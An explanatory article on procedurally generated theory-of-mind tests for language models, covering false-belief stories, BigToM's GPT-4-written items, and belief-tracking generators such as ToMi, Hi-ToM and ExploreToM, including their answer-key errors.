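# Procedurally generated theory-of-mind tests for language models, and how their results compare with human answers

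## False-belief tests and why researchers generate them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability, and developmental psychologists soon adopted it to study how children come to understand other people. More recently, computer scientists have given similar tests to language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word. A typical test item is a short story followed by a question about what a character believes, wants or will do. Many of the newer tests are procedurally generated, meaning that researchers specify a story's structure once and use a program, a language model or both to produce hundreds or thousands of versions with their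 answers. They can then give the same items to people and models and compare the results.

### The classic stories

Most of these tests descend from an experiment that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. In its best-known story, as retold in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001), a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child being tested has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back, and the right answer is the cupboard. Psychologists call this an unexpected-transfer story. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith restaged it with two dolls in 1985, and their version gave the task its popular name, the Sally–Anne test. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, Anne moves it to her own box, and the child has to say where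 Sally will look for it.

To answer "cupboard", a child who knows that the chocolate is in the drawer must predict Maxi's behaviour from where Maxi last saw it. Bloom and German (2000), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, point out that one person can often predict another's actions from the state of the world, without considering the other's mind. Somebody who knows that there is chocolate in a basket, and sees a hungry person searching, may expect that person to look in the basket just because the food is there. When the character's belief matches the facts, reasoning from either one leads to the same prediction. A false-belief item makes the predictions differ by having the character miss a change.

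Young children fail false-belief tests. In Wimmer and Perner's study, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of two stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine, according to the abstract reproduced in the online catalogue PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry. When the four- to six-year-olds erred, they had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of cases. Wellman and colleagues later pooled 178 studies and found that children up to about three years and five months scored below the 50% that guessing would give, because they consistently chose the place where the object really was. Children were right half the time at 44 months and about 75% of the time a year later.

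The second classic story uses a mislabelled container. A child sees a crayon box, says that it holds crayons, then opens it and finds candies. The child is then asked what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. Mary's false belief would come from the misleading label rather than an earlier observation, but the child must again set aside what they know and answer from what Mary has had the chance to learn.

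The meta-analysis found that several features of such stories did not affect their difficulty, which may be its most useful finding for anyone who wants to mass-produce them. Transfer stories and container stories were equally hard, as were questions about where Maxi will look, what he thinks and what he will say. It also did not matter whether Maxi was a doll, a puppet or a real person. Other changes helped. At the age when children are right half the time, telling them that somebody moved the object as a deliberate trick raised the figure to 66%, and removing the object altogether (the chocolate has been eaten, for example) raised it to 68%. Stating the character's belief also helped, though in some versions the child could then answer just by repeating the sentence. A test-maker therefore has reason to change names, boxes and objects freely, but to be careful with motives, endings and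 any sentence that states what a character thinks. This evidence comes from children, and a language model might well give a wrong answer because of a change that no child would notice.

### The true-belief version

A respondent can answer a single false-belief item correctly without working out what the character believes. Maxi's story has only two possible places, so the rule "a character who missed something will go to the wrong place" gives the right answer. Researchers therefore pair the item with a true-belief item, a matched version in which the character notices the change and so has a correct belief. In the true-belief version of Maxi's story, he watches his mother move the chocolate, and the right answer is now the drawer.

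Usually the character in the true-belief story also goes out for a while after seeing the move, which keeps the two stories as alike as possible. In *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) describe two simple rules that would each get only one of the two items right. A child who always answers with the object's real location passes the true-belief item but fails the false-belief item. A child who assumes that anyone whose view was interrupted will make a mistake passes only the false-belief item. To get both right, the child has to work out what this particular character saw and what followed from it.

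According to Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, psychologists devised the true-belief version to check that children under four, who fail the false-belief story, could follow the plot. The younger children could, but unexpectedly, many children start to fail the true-belief version from about age four, just when they begin to pass the false-belief one. They say the character will look in the first place even though she saw the object move. Children consistently get both right only at around eight to ten.

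William Fabricius and his colleagues take this as a sign that children of four and five have no real concept of belief and use the interrupted-view rule. Schidelko and Rakoczy think children go wrong because the answer is so obvious that they suspect a catch. They tested 165 children aged four to seven, and in the most telling condition put two characters into one story, one with a true belief and one with a false belief. This gave the true-belief question a point, but the character who held the true belief still left the scene, so children using the interrupted-view rule should still have answered it wrongly. The children did well on both questions. Fabricius replied that the four-and-a-half-year-olds were at chance, scoring 55%. Rakoczy and Schidelko answer that this figure includes children who had already failed a separate false-belief test, and that among those who had passed it every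 age group scored at least 75%. Their case looks stronger, though they concede that the decisive analysis was exploratory, meaning not registered in advance. A wrong answer to a true-belief item can come from an odd question as well as from a failure to track belief, and test-makers can make the question less odd by using a story in which somebody could plausibly be mistaken.

### First-order and second-order questions

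"Where does Sally think the marble is?" is a first-order question because it concerns a belief about the world. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is a second-order question because it concerns a belief about another person's belief. Children usually master second-order questions about two years after first-order ones.

In the ordinary Sally–Anne story, both questions have the same answer, the basket, so a respondent could ignore Anne's point of view and still be right. A proper second-order item needs one more event. Suppose Sally looks back through the window and sees Anne move the marble to the box, but Anne does not notice her. Sally will now look in the box, while Anne expects her to look in the basket. To answer correctly, the respondent has to keep track of where the marble is, what Sally knows about it, and what Anne knows about Sally. Each additional order adds another layer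 and makes it harder for the person writing the story to be sure of the right answer.

### How the tests reached language models

In early tests on ToMi, a set of question-and-answer stories modelled on the Sally–Anne test, GPT-3 models (OpenAI's large models of 2020 to 2022) scored at most 60% on questions about characters' mental states, compared with 90 to 100% on questions of fact. *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?* (2022) reports that on a written false-belief task, both people's and GPT-3's answers varied with what the characters had reason to believe.

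*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) drew wide attention. Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted the first version in February 2023 and revised it twice that year after reviewers' comments. He reasoned that the classic stories were probably in the models' training data, so he had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new ones, 20 with mislabelled containers and 20 with unexpected transfers. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and does not look inside. The model had to complete two sentences, one about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and one about what she tells a friend she has found. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, completed the first with "popcorn" and the second with "chocolate" in all 1,000 attempts at each.

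Kosinski counted a task as solved only if a model answered all sixteen of its prompts correctly. Each task had eight stories, with two prompts for each. The stories were the false-belief story, three true-belief versions of it (in Sam's case, she looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag holds), and a copy of all four with popcorn and chocolate swapped. The older and smaller models solved no tasks. GPT-3-davinci-003, the last of the GPT-3 models, solved 20%. GPT-4 solved 75%, with 90% of the container tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. Kosinski compared GPT-4's result with the average performance of six-year-olds. The comparison is loose because the figures for children count single questions, usually about a story that somebody acted out or told in person, while a model failed a whole task if it got one of the sixteen prompts wrong.

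The models' scores fell between versions of the study. GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of the original tasks. It solved 60% after Kosinski revised the stories to remove flaws that reviewers had found, and 20% after he added the true-belief versions. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. Most of the older model's apparent success depended on the wording of the items and the absence of controls, which readers of the first version could not have known. Kosinski concluded that something like theory of mind may have emerged in the larger models as a by-product of learning language. Others disputed this at once, including Tomer Ullman, who showed that small changes to such stories could make GPT-3.5 fail.

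These results are from 2022 and 2023 models. Leading models now routinely pass the classic stories, so passing Sally–Anne no longer distinguishes one model from another.

### Contamination, and the case for generating items

Kosinski commissioned new stories because he suspected contamination, the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Psychologists have published and discussed Maxi, Sally and the Smarties tube for four decades, and a model trained on those texts may be able to complete the stories from memory. Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a broad set of tests and found GPT-4 at or above human level on false beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report the objection that such results overestimate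 the models, because tests from earlier work were probably in GPT-4's training data. They add that when Chen and colleagues built a set of tests from scratch in 2024, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. The two studies used different questions, so the gap does not measure contamination, but it is in the direction one would expect from contamination.

Close variants are harder to deal with than copied items, because a story about Sam and a bag of popcorn has new words but an old plot. Kosinski replies that a memorised plot would not be enough, since the model would still have to adapt it to the true-belief and reversed versions. He adds that some exposure to stories about mistaken people is essential to his argument, since children also seem to learn about minds partly from stories. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory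 of mind?*, accept that his controls exclude simple rules but want researchers to test other explanations as well, such as associative learning, in which a model picks up which words tend to go together in such stories. To settle that disagreement, researchers would need many stories that differ in structure, not only in wording.

Writing false-belief tests by hand produces few of them. Kosinski's forty tasks required an assistant, a round of reviewers and two revisions, and GPT-4's score of 75% on them still had a margin of error of nine percentage points either way. Kosinski also put the tasks online for others to check, so any model trained since then may have been trained on them.

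Researchers therefore use generators, procedures that produce many stories, questions and answers from one specification. There are two main kinds. In one, a language model fills a template. The researchers fix the causal structure (a character wants something and forms a belief from what they see, then something changes), and the model supplies a new setting, such as a barista and a jug of milk. In the other, a program simulates events. It tracks rooms, objects and characters, and after each event it updates the beliefs of only the characters who saw it, so the same computation produces both the story and the answer. In a review of such tests, *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025) list BigToM among those with partly AI-generated text and ToMi among those without any, and they class Kosinski's tasks as human-written.

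A generator solves the problem of quantity. Three questions remain for anyone reading a score from the resulting test.

A program can produce ten thousand stories that no one has read but that all have the same underlying structure as the Maxi story, so an unread story is not necessarily a new test item.

Even careful test makers have trouble getting the answer key right. The key is the set of answers that they or their program count as correct. In one of Kosinski's tasks, a model might say that a detective expects a container to hold "valuable evidence". That answer counted as wrong because the key required a specific item, such as bullets or pills, although Kosinski grants that some answers of this sort were not evidently mistaken. A person can read every odd reply to forty tasks, but nobody will do that for thousands of generated stories. An error in the template or the simulation also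 recurs in all of those stories.

A human-like score on a false-belief test does not necessarily mean that a model infers beliefs the way humans do. GPT-3-davinci-003 initially scored 90% on Kosinski's stories, which would be a good score for a four-year-old. It lost most of that score when Kosinski corrected the stories and added versions in which the character sees what happens and so has no false belief.

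## Writing items by filling a causal template

Researchers who simply ask a language model for theory-of-mind stories have little control over how the stories differ. To gain more control, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues built BigToM, introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), from a causal template, a fixed set of linked slots that the model fills anew for each story. GPT-4 wrote the sentences, and the researchers combined them into 5,000 items. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) uses some of these items to look for links between theory of mind and the understanding of implied meaning in language models.

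### From causal graph to finished story

Gandhi and colleagues began by drawing a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows point from causes to their effects. A character's perceptions lead to her beliefs, and her beliefs and desires together lead to her actions. An event then changes the world, and her next beliefs and actions depend on whether she perceives the event.

They then turned the graph into a prompt for GPT-4, which had to write exactly one sentence for each slot. The first slots cover the setting, what the character wants, what she perceives and what she believes as a result. The next slot is an event that must put an object into "another extreme state" without mentioning the character. GPT-4 also had to write one sentence in which the character notices the event and one in which she does not, along with one action that suits the object's new state and one that suits its old state.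 The remaining slots hold the questions, a pair of answers to each, and a harmless event for control conditions, such as a musician starting to play. Each prompt included three finished examples and a request for uncommon names and varied settings.

The team also tried two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo, but these often made common-sense mistakes. Splitting the work into stages and having the model criticise and revise its own drafts helped, but too many mistakes remained. GPT-4 wrote reliable stories in a single pass, and nobody edited them by hand.

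In the last step, the researchers choose a condition and join its sentences into a story. The condition also determines which answer is correct. If the story includes the sentence in which the character notices the event, the correct answer is the one GPT-4 wrote for an aware character.

Each filled template yields 25 items. Twenty-four of them combine three kinds of inference with three two-way choices: whether the character's belief is true or false, whether the character's initial belief is stated or left out, and whether the event is the real one or the harmless one (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24). The remaining item stops before the event and asks what the character believes at that point. The 200 filled templates therefore yield 5,000 items.

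The test still has only 200 situations, and items from the same template share most of their sentences. If GPT-4 wrote a confusing event, that event appears in twelve items. A margin of error calculated as if the test had 5,000 independent stories will be too small.

The situations vary a good deal. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 label them, and it listed 154 things that change, such as temperature, visibility or the tuning of an instrument, and 76 causes of change, such as rainfall or monkeys. In most expert-written items, by comparison, a person moves an object from one place to another. The researchers concede that their sentences have a similar structure across stories, and suggest having a model paraphrase them.

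### The barista story in three versions

Noor, a barista, wants to make a latte for a customer who asked for oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk and believes that it contains oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The six items below all begin this way and differ only in the last sentence of the story and the question.

| Item | Last sentence of the story | Question | Correct answer |
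|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief, true-belief version | Noor sees the swap | What does Noor believe is in the pitcher? | Almond milk |
| Forward belief, false-belief version | Noor does not see the swap | What does Noor believe is in the pitcher? | Oat milk |
| Forward action, true-belief version | Noor sees the swap | What will Noor do? | Go back to the fridge for oat milk |
| Forward action, false-belief version | Noor does not see the swap | What will Noor do? | Make the latte with the milk in the pitcher |
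| Backward belief, true-belief version | Noor goes back to the fridge for oat milk | What does Noor believe is in the pitcher? | Almond milk |
| Backward belief, false-belief version | Noor makes the latte with the milk in the pitcher | What does Noor believe is in the pitcher? | Oat milk |

The forward-belief and forward-action stories are identical. The action question is harder because the respondent has to work out Noor's belief and then combine it with what she wants. Someone who knows that she missed the swap but forgets that she is trying to serve oat milk has no basis for predicting what she will do.

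The backward-belief items replace the sentence about whether Noor saw the swap with a sentence describing one of her actions, which served as an answer to the action question. The respondent has to infer what Noor believes from what she does, which also requires considering whether she noticed the swap. People, too, find these items the hardest.

### What the probabilities sum over

Gandhi and colleagues write each inference as a probability. For forward belief, the expression is

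P(Belief | Percept)

which is the probability that Noor holds a certain belief, given what she saw. For forward action, they write

Σ_Belief P(Action | Percept, Desire, Belief)

where the sign Σ means that one adds up the values for all the beliefs that Noor might hold. The sum is there because the story does not state what she believes after the swap. But the expression leaves out how likely each belief is. Suppose that Noor would go back to the fridge with a probability of 0.9 if she thought the pitcher held almond milk, and 0.2 if she thought it held oat milk (she might want something else from the fridge). Adding these gives 1.1, which cannot be a probability. Each term has to be weighted by the chance that Noor holds the belief in question:

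P(Action | Percept, Desire) = Σ_Belief P(Action | Desire, Belief) × P(Belief | Percept)

If Noor saw the swap and is therefore sure the pitcher holds almond milk, the result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.9.

The notation for backward belief has a bigger problem. The paper has

Σ_Percept Σ_Belief P(Action | Desire, Percept, Belief)

so the sum runs over what Noor may have seen and also over what she may believe. The result concerns the action, which the respondent already knows from the story. The belief, which is what the question is about, disappears in the sum. To get a probability for the belief, one needs Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from an effect back to its possible causes:

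P(Belief | Action, Desire) ∝ P(Action | Desire, Belief) × Σ_Percept P(Belief | Percept) × P(Percept)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". We compute the right-hand side for each belief and then scale the results so that they add up to 1. The sum now covers only what Noor may have seen. A belief is probable if it would make the action likely and Noor could easily have come to hold it.

With the same made-up numbers, suppose Noor goes back to the fridge. If she had an even chance of noticing the swap, the probability that she believes the pitcher holds almond milk is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. But she was busy with something else, and if her chance of noticing was only one in five, the probability drops to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16), or about 53%. The story does not specify how likely she was to notice, so two careful readers can disagree about a backward item without either making a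 mistake.

The loose notation doesn't affect BigToM's answer key, since the key comes from the slots and nobody computes these sums. The weighting can be useful in practice, though. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a language model proposes several hypotheses about what a character is thinking and rates how likely the character's next action would be under each. Hypotheses that make the action likely get more weight in the next step.

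### How good the items are

Two of BigToM's authors independently read 100 of the filled templates in all 25 conditions (2,500 items). One judged that 92% of the stories followed the intended structure, and the other 96%. Their average ratings for whether the stories tested the intended behaviour were 4.33 and 4.35 out of 5.

According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4 departed from the template's structure about 2 to 3% of the time. The researchers could catch these cases while processing the output, and discarded them. Another 1 to 2% of items contained a common-sense error about whether the character would be aware of the change. These errors are harder to catch because every sentence is in the right place in the template. Elsewhere, the paper gives a rate of about 3% for common-sense errors. None of these rates is high for unedited text, but the people who counted the errors also designed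 the test.

The researchers therefore recruited 200 people online to compare BigToM with older tests. Each person rated twenty items from BigToM, five from SocialIQa (a large test written by crowd workers) and five written by experts, including some of Kosinski's. They used a five-point scale to rate how easy the story was to understand, whether the question and answers fitted it, and whether the correct answer was clear. BigToM had the highest average on all three. Overall, it scored 1.15 points higher than SocialIQa and 0.26 points higher than the expert-written items. Its largest lead over SocialIQa was 1.54 points, for the clarity of the correct answer.

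That is a good result for model-written stories, but the participants saw only forward-belief items, the most straightforward in BigToM, so the study has no outside ratings of the forward-action or backward-belief items. The participants also judged how clear an item seemed, and people can find a question clear and still disagree about the answer.

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues later picked 30 BigToM items at random and asked participants to rate how far they agreed with each of the two answers. Across 285 responses, the higher-rated answer matched the key 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim and colleagues had noticed incoherent stories and wrong answers in BigToM, so they had 510 people re-annotate 600 randomly chosen items and kept only the 249 with more than 90% agreement.

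The other 351 items were not necessarily all faulty. If ten or fewer people answered an item, a single dissenter was enough to remove it, and some backward items are uncertain by nature. Still, a test-maker going by the error rates in the original paper would expect to lose a few items in a hundred, and Kim and colleagues lost more than half. The 249 items that people agreed on are also easy for later models. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, got 98% of them right.

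A sample item in Gandhi and colleagues' paper shows how an item can end up with a doubtful answer. Azola gets a message that a parcel with a book she ordered is on her doorstep. The wind blows the parcel away, and a neighbour replaces it with one containing a hand-knit scarf. Azola then retrieves the original parcel. The question is whether she believes that "the package" contains the book or the scarf, and the correct answer is supposed to be the scarf.

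Most readers would probably say the book, because the last parcel in the story is the one with the book in it, and Azola has just gone to fetch it. The official answer makes sense only if "the package" means the one on the doorstep, and even then Azola would have to know what is inside a parcel she may never have opened. The fault comes from how the item was put together. "Azola retrieves the original package" is a good answer when the question is what she will do after seeing the swap. A backward item moves that sentence to the end of the story, where it changes which parcel the question seems to be about.

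Another sample item has a different fault with the same cause. A baker listens to a street musician and starts baking cookies, and the respondent has to say whether the baker thinks the oven is hot or has cooled down because of "the power outage". The story has no power outage. The outage belonged to the original event, which was replaced with a harmless one, but the question was left unchanged. Most people will still choose the right answer, but they may well think they missed part of the story.

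The pearl-diver item is more defensible. Mei dives for an oyster after an octopus has opened it and revealed that there is no pearl inside. According to the answer key, she believes it contains a pearl. That is the more likely explanation, but she could also be going down for a closer look. Rewriting the question would fix the parcel item but would not help much here, because Mei's dive reveals so little about what she saw.

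### The circularity objection

Researchers used GPT-4 to write BigToM and then tested GPT-4 on it. One objection is that a model will do well on items it wrote, so a high score may show little more than consistency between its test answers and the answers it wrote.

Gandhi and colleagues reply that writing an item and answering it are different tasks. When GPT-4 fills the template, it has access to the whole situation, including whether the character noticed the event. When it takes the test, it gets only some of the sentences and has to infer the rest. They point out that GPT-4 did not get a perfect score on its own stories, so being able to write them was evidently not enough to answer every question about them correctly.

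This reply is most convincing for backward belief, because GPT-4 wrote what a character would do given what she knew, and must now infer what she knew from what she did. The reply is weaker for the forward questions, because answering them repeats a step GPT-4 already took when it filled in the answers. This hardly matters for forward belief, since anybody can check that a barista who missed the swap still thinks she has oat milk. It matters more for forward action, where the researchers say they assume GPT-4 is good at predicting what a person with a given belief and desire would do. If a prediction is wrong, the mistake goes into the answer key, and GPT-4 will probably make it again when it takes the test.

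Evidence from other subjects suggests that models do repeat their mistakes in this way. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding and then take one another's. The models generally did better on their own tests than expected from their results on human-written ones. Wrong answers in the key accounted for about two thirds of this advantage in mathematics and four fifths in language understanding, while familiar topics and a familiar writing style contributed much less. In BigToM, the condition determines which of two answers is correct, so GPT-4 had fewer chances to put its own errors into the key, and those were mainly in the action sentences.

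To test the objection that models have an advantage on their own stories, Gandhi and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 2 fill 30 templates, which gave 750 items. They then tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 on both these items and the ones GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 got 86% right on each set, while Claude 2 got 68% on its own items and 71% on GPT-4's. If models had such an advantage, GPT-4's lead should have been larger on the stories it wrote, but it was slightly smaller, at 15 points compared with 18 on Claude 2's.

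That rules out a large advantage, but thirty templates are too few to rule out a modest one. Although the researchers' statistical test found no significant effect (p = 0.62), the same figures are compatible with a combined advantage for the two models that would raise the odds of a correct answer by nearly half, enough to take a model from 80% to about 85%. Even a larger comparison could not reveal a bias that the two models share. Claude 2 filled the same template as GPT-4, and both had presumably learned from similar text. If both make the same mistakes about how people behave, each model's answers will match the other's answer key even where the key is wrong.

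Studies of other tests give mixed results on whether models have an advantage on tests they write. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts for translation and grade the results, and each model ranked itself first. But part of that bias came from the grading, which BigToM does not need because its questions are multiple choice. The bias was strongest in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models' writing is repetitive. Xu and colleagues report that such model-specific patterns are minimal in languages with plenty of training data, which would include English. *ProMQA* (2024), a set of questions about practical step-by-step activities, showed no sign that models do better on questions they wrote, although they wrote the questions from text and answered them from both text and images.

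The circularity objection therefore probably explains little of GPT-4's score on BigToM. But the parcel item would be just as doubtful if Claude 2 had written it, and neither of the researchers' replies addresses whether the answer key is right. To check the key, people have to answer the items before anyone scores a model on them. *CogToM* (2026), a more recent theory-of-mind test, used 42 trained graduate students to check its questions and answers. Where the students disagreed with GPT-5.1's answers or thought an item was badly made, its team reviewed the item and revised or dropped it.

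## Simulating events and computing each character's beliefs

In BigToM, GPT-4 wrote the answers along with the stories. Generators that simulate events instead compute the answers with code called a belief tracker. The answers then don't depend on a language model, but the code can still be wrong, and one widely used test of this kind was released with a faulty tracker.

### How a belief tracker works

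At each point in the story, the program stores a state, which records where every person and object is, what each character believes about these locations, and what each character thinks the others believe. An action turns one state into the next, and it can happen only if its preconditions hold. For example, a character must be in a room to leave it. The characters who perceive an action are its witnesses, and the change the program then makes to the stored beliefs is called a belief update.

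*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) bases these updates on who witnessed the event. The program changes what Omar believes only if Omar witnessed it, and changes what Omar thinks Ruth believes only if both of them did. A longer chain of beliefs changes only if everyone in the chain witnessed the event.

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena share an office with a drawer, a cupboard and a box, and nobody can see inside these when they are closed. The table shows the state after each of six events.

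| Event | Where the stapler is | Ruth believes | Omar believes | Lena believes | Omar thinks Ruth believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ruth puts the stapler in the drawer while the others watch | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| 2. Ruth leaves the office | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| 3. Omar moves the stapler to the cupboard while Lena watches | Cupboard | Drawer | Cupboard | Cupboard | Drawer |
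| 4. Omar leaves the office | Cupboard | Drawer | Cupboard | Cupboard | Drawer |
| 5. Lena moves the stapler to the box | Box | Drawer | Cupboard | Box | Drawer |
| 6. Lena phones Ruth and tells her that the stapler is in the box | Box | Box | Cupboard | Box | Drawer |

The last row contains the answers. The stapler is in the box. Omar will look in the cupboard, because he left before Lena moved the stapler. He thinks Ruth will look in the drawer, because he knows that she didn't see him move it, and he doesn't know that Lena phoned her. For a question about an earlier moment, the program reads an earlier row. Before the phone call, for example, Ruth would have looked in the drawer.

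These answers depend on conventions that the story may not mention. Suppose that Ruth walks back into the office at event 6 instead of getting a call. If the containers are closed, she still expects to find the stapler in the drawer. If they are transparent, she sees it in the box as soon as she comes in, so the answer key changes.

Arodi and Cheung (2021) list three more assumptions in *Textual Time Travel* and build them into a model for answering such questions. Characters perceive only what is in their current location, they take their latest information to be correct, and they expect everyone else to do the same. These defaults are sensible for a short story, but in real life someone who has been away for a week may well suspect that an object has been moved.

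### From fixed plots to ToMi

The first large tests of this kind hardly needed a belief tracker. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, generated stories from a grammar, a set of rules about which people and objects can take part in which actions. They used three plots, in which Anne moves milk from the fridge to the pantry. Two are the usual true-belief and false-belief stories. In the third, Sally misses the move, then returns after Anne has left and learns where the milk is without Anne knowing.

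Each plot has four questions: where the milk was at first, where it is now, where Sally will look, and where Anne thinks Sally will look. Since the order of events within a plot never changes, a table with twelve entries covers every answer. In the third plot, for example, Sally will look in the pantry, but Anne expects her to look in the fridge.

Nematzadeh and her colleagues made all containers transparent, so Sally learns where the milk is just by walking in. With opaque containers, the stories would have needed a sentence such as "Sally looks inside the pantry", and a model could have learned to give a certain answer whenever that sentence appeared. They trained small neural networks on 10,000 examples, so such cues were a serious concern. None of the networks mastered the full set of questions.

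Because the plots were fixed, a network could learn which sequence of sentences goes with which answer. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, Le, Boureau and Nickel tried to avoid this pattern in ToMi, the 2019 test on which GPT-3 later did badly. Their generator shuffles the events, so Anne may move the object before or after Sally leaves, and Sally may later return to the same room or enter a different one. A third character sometimes comes and goes, and the generator adds irrelevant sentences, such as one saying that somebody loves the strawberry or hates a suitcase.

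Because the order of events is no longer fixed, a story's type isn't known in advance. The program therefore tracks the characters' beliefs as it generates each story, then classifies the story once it is finished. It keeps generating stories and discarding surplus ones until it has the same number of each of the three types.

### Wrong labels and missing rooms

While examining their own model's mistakes, Arodi and Cheung found that ToMi's tracker was faulty. In one story, Liam leaves the bedroom, and Hunter then moves a pineapple from the green cupboard to the blue pantry. The test question is where Liam thinks Hunter will look for the pineapple. The answer key gave the blue pantry, although Liam did not know about the move.

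The code did not correctly update some second-order beliefs when a character left before the move or entered a different room after leaving. Arodi and Cheung fixed both errors and generated 1,000 new stories.

This bug introduced systematic error, not just random noise. In both examples they give, the wrong answer in the key is the object's real location. A model that ignored the characters' beliefs and reported where the pineapple was would have gained a point, while a model that reasoned correctly about Liam would have lost one.

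ToMi's other problem is less clearly a coding error. In one of its story templates, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, an object is in a basket, and Ethan goes to the kitchen. Oliver then moves the object to another container. According to the answer key, Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket.

Sclar and colleagues gave 20 people one of two versions of this story. 80% of the answers matched the answer key when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to a pantry. A pantry is usually in or near a kitchen, where Ethan now is, so people reasonably inferred that he would know about the apple. The program had put the basket and the pantry in the front yard, but the story didn't mention this.

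The sample was small, at twenty people, but the difference is large. It shows that test-makers can't always change objects as freely as the research on children suggests, because a random choice can introduce facts about the world that affect the answer. To address this, Sclar and colleagues added a sentence after each mention of a container saying which room it was in.

### Longer chains and characters who lie

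ToMi stops at second-order questions. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to the fourth order, with questions such as "Where does Charlotte think Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is?" Its stories have five characters and up to three chapters, and average about 26 lines, compared with nine in ToMi. A tracker for five characters has to cover 20 possible second-order beliefs about an object (5 × 4) and 320 fourth-order ones (5 × 4 × 4 × 4), even if it leaves out beliefs about one's own beliefs.

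Guessing also works less well on Hi-ToM than on ToMi. In ToMi, the correct answer is always one of the two containers that held the object. Hi-ToM's questions have 15 options, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes, so a model that guesses will be right less than 7% of the time. GPT-4 answered about 59% of Hi-ToM's questions correctly in June 2023, and did worse as the chain of beliefs got longer.

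Hi-ToM also adds deception. In half of the stories, characters make false claims about where things are, either to everybody or to one person in private. The tracker assumes that a listener trusts any speaker who left the room later than the listener did. In the carrot story, William leaves first, Charlotte later, and Hannah last. When Charlotte says that the carrot is in the green envelope, William believes her and Hannah does not.

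He and colleagues justify this on the grounds that someone who stayed longer may have more up-to-date information. But the list of assumptions they attach to each story also includes a warning that all the characters tend to lie, and a person who took this seriously might not believe Charlotte at all. A wrong answer in these stories may therefore come from failing to apply an unusual rule rather than failing to track beliefs. Respondents are shown the rule, though, whereas ToMi doesn't tell them where the pantry is.

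### ExploreToM's action language

Characters in these tests can do little except move things and come and go. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a generator, ExploreToM, that allows more actions. Its characters can enter and leave rooms, move an object to another container or room, or change its condition, for instance by salting an apple. They can also tell one person or a whole room about a change, or chat about some topic, at any point in the story. A language model suggests names, rooms, objects and containers that suit one another, but it plays no part in computing the answers.

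Each action is a function that takes the world w, the first-order beliefs b₁ and the second-order beliefs b₂, and returns updated versions of all three. When Beth leaves the kitchen, the precondition is that she is in it. The witnesses, W, are all the people in the kitchen just before she goes, including Beth. The main updates are:

w′(Beth) = not in the kitchen

b₁′(p, Beth) = not in the kitchen, for every person p in W

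b₂′(p, q, Beth) = not in the kitchen, for every p and q who are both in W

The first line changes the facts. The second gives everyone in the kitchen the belief that Beth has gone. The third makes each of them aware that the others know this too. People elsewhere still think she is in the kitchen, and the witnesses expect them to think so. (The paper's formula assigns this belief to everybody outside, which is right only for people who knew that Beth was in the kitchen in the first place. It is safer to leave their beliefs unchanged.)

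Programmers have to write such rules by hand for every new action, which limits the number of actions. Sclar and colleagues group actions that have the same consequences for belief, so one rule can serve for many different sentences. Peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate both change something visible. Poisoning an apple and moving it from a drawer to a fridge both change something invisible, because people who weren't there have no reason to suspect anything.

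ExploreToM also allows for secret observers and distracted witnesses. In earlier trackers, any two people who witness an event each know that the other saw it. Suppose Ruth watches over a security camera as Lena moves the stapler to the box at event 5. Ruth now believes it is in the box and knows that Lena believes this too, but Lena still thinks Ruth expects it to be in the drawer. Or suppose Lena is looking at her phone when Omar moves the stapler at event 3. She still believes it is in the drawer, while Omar assumes she saw him move it. In both cases, the tracker has to update one person's beliefs about what the other thinks, but not the reverse.

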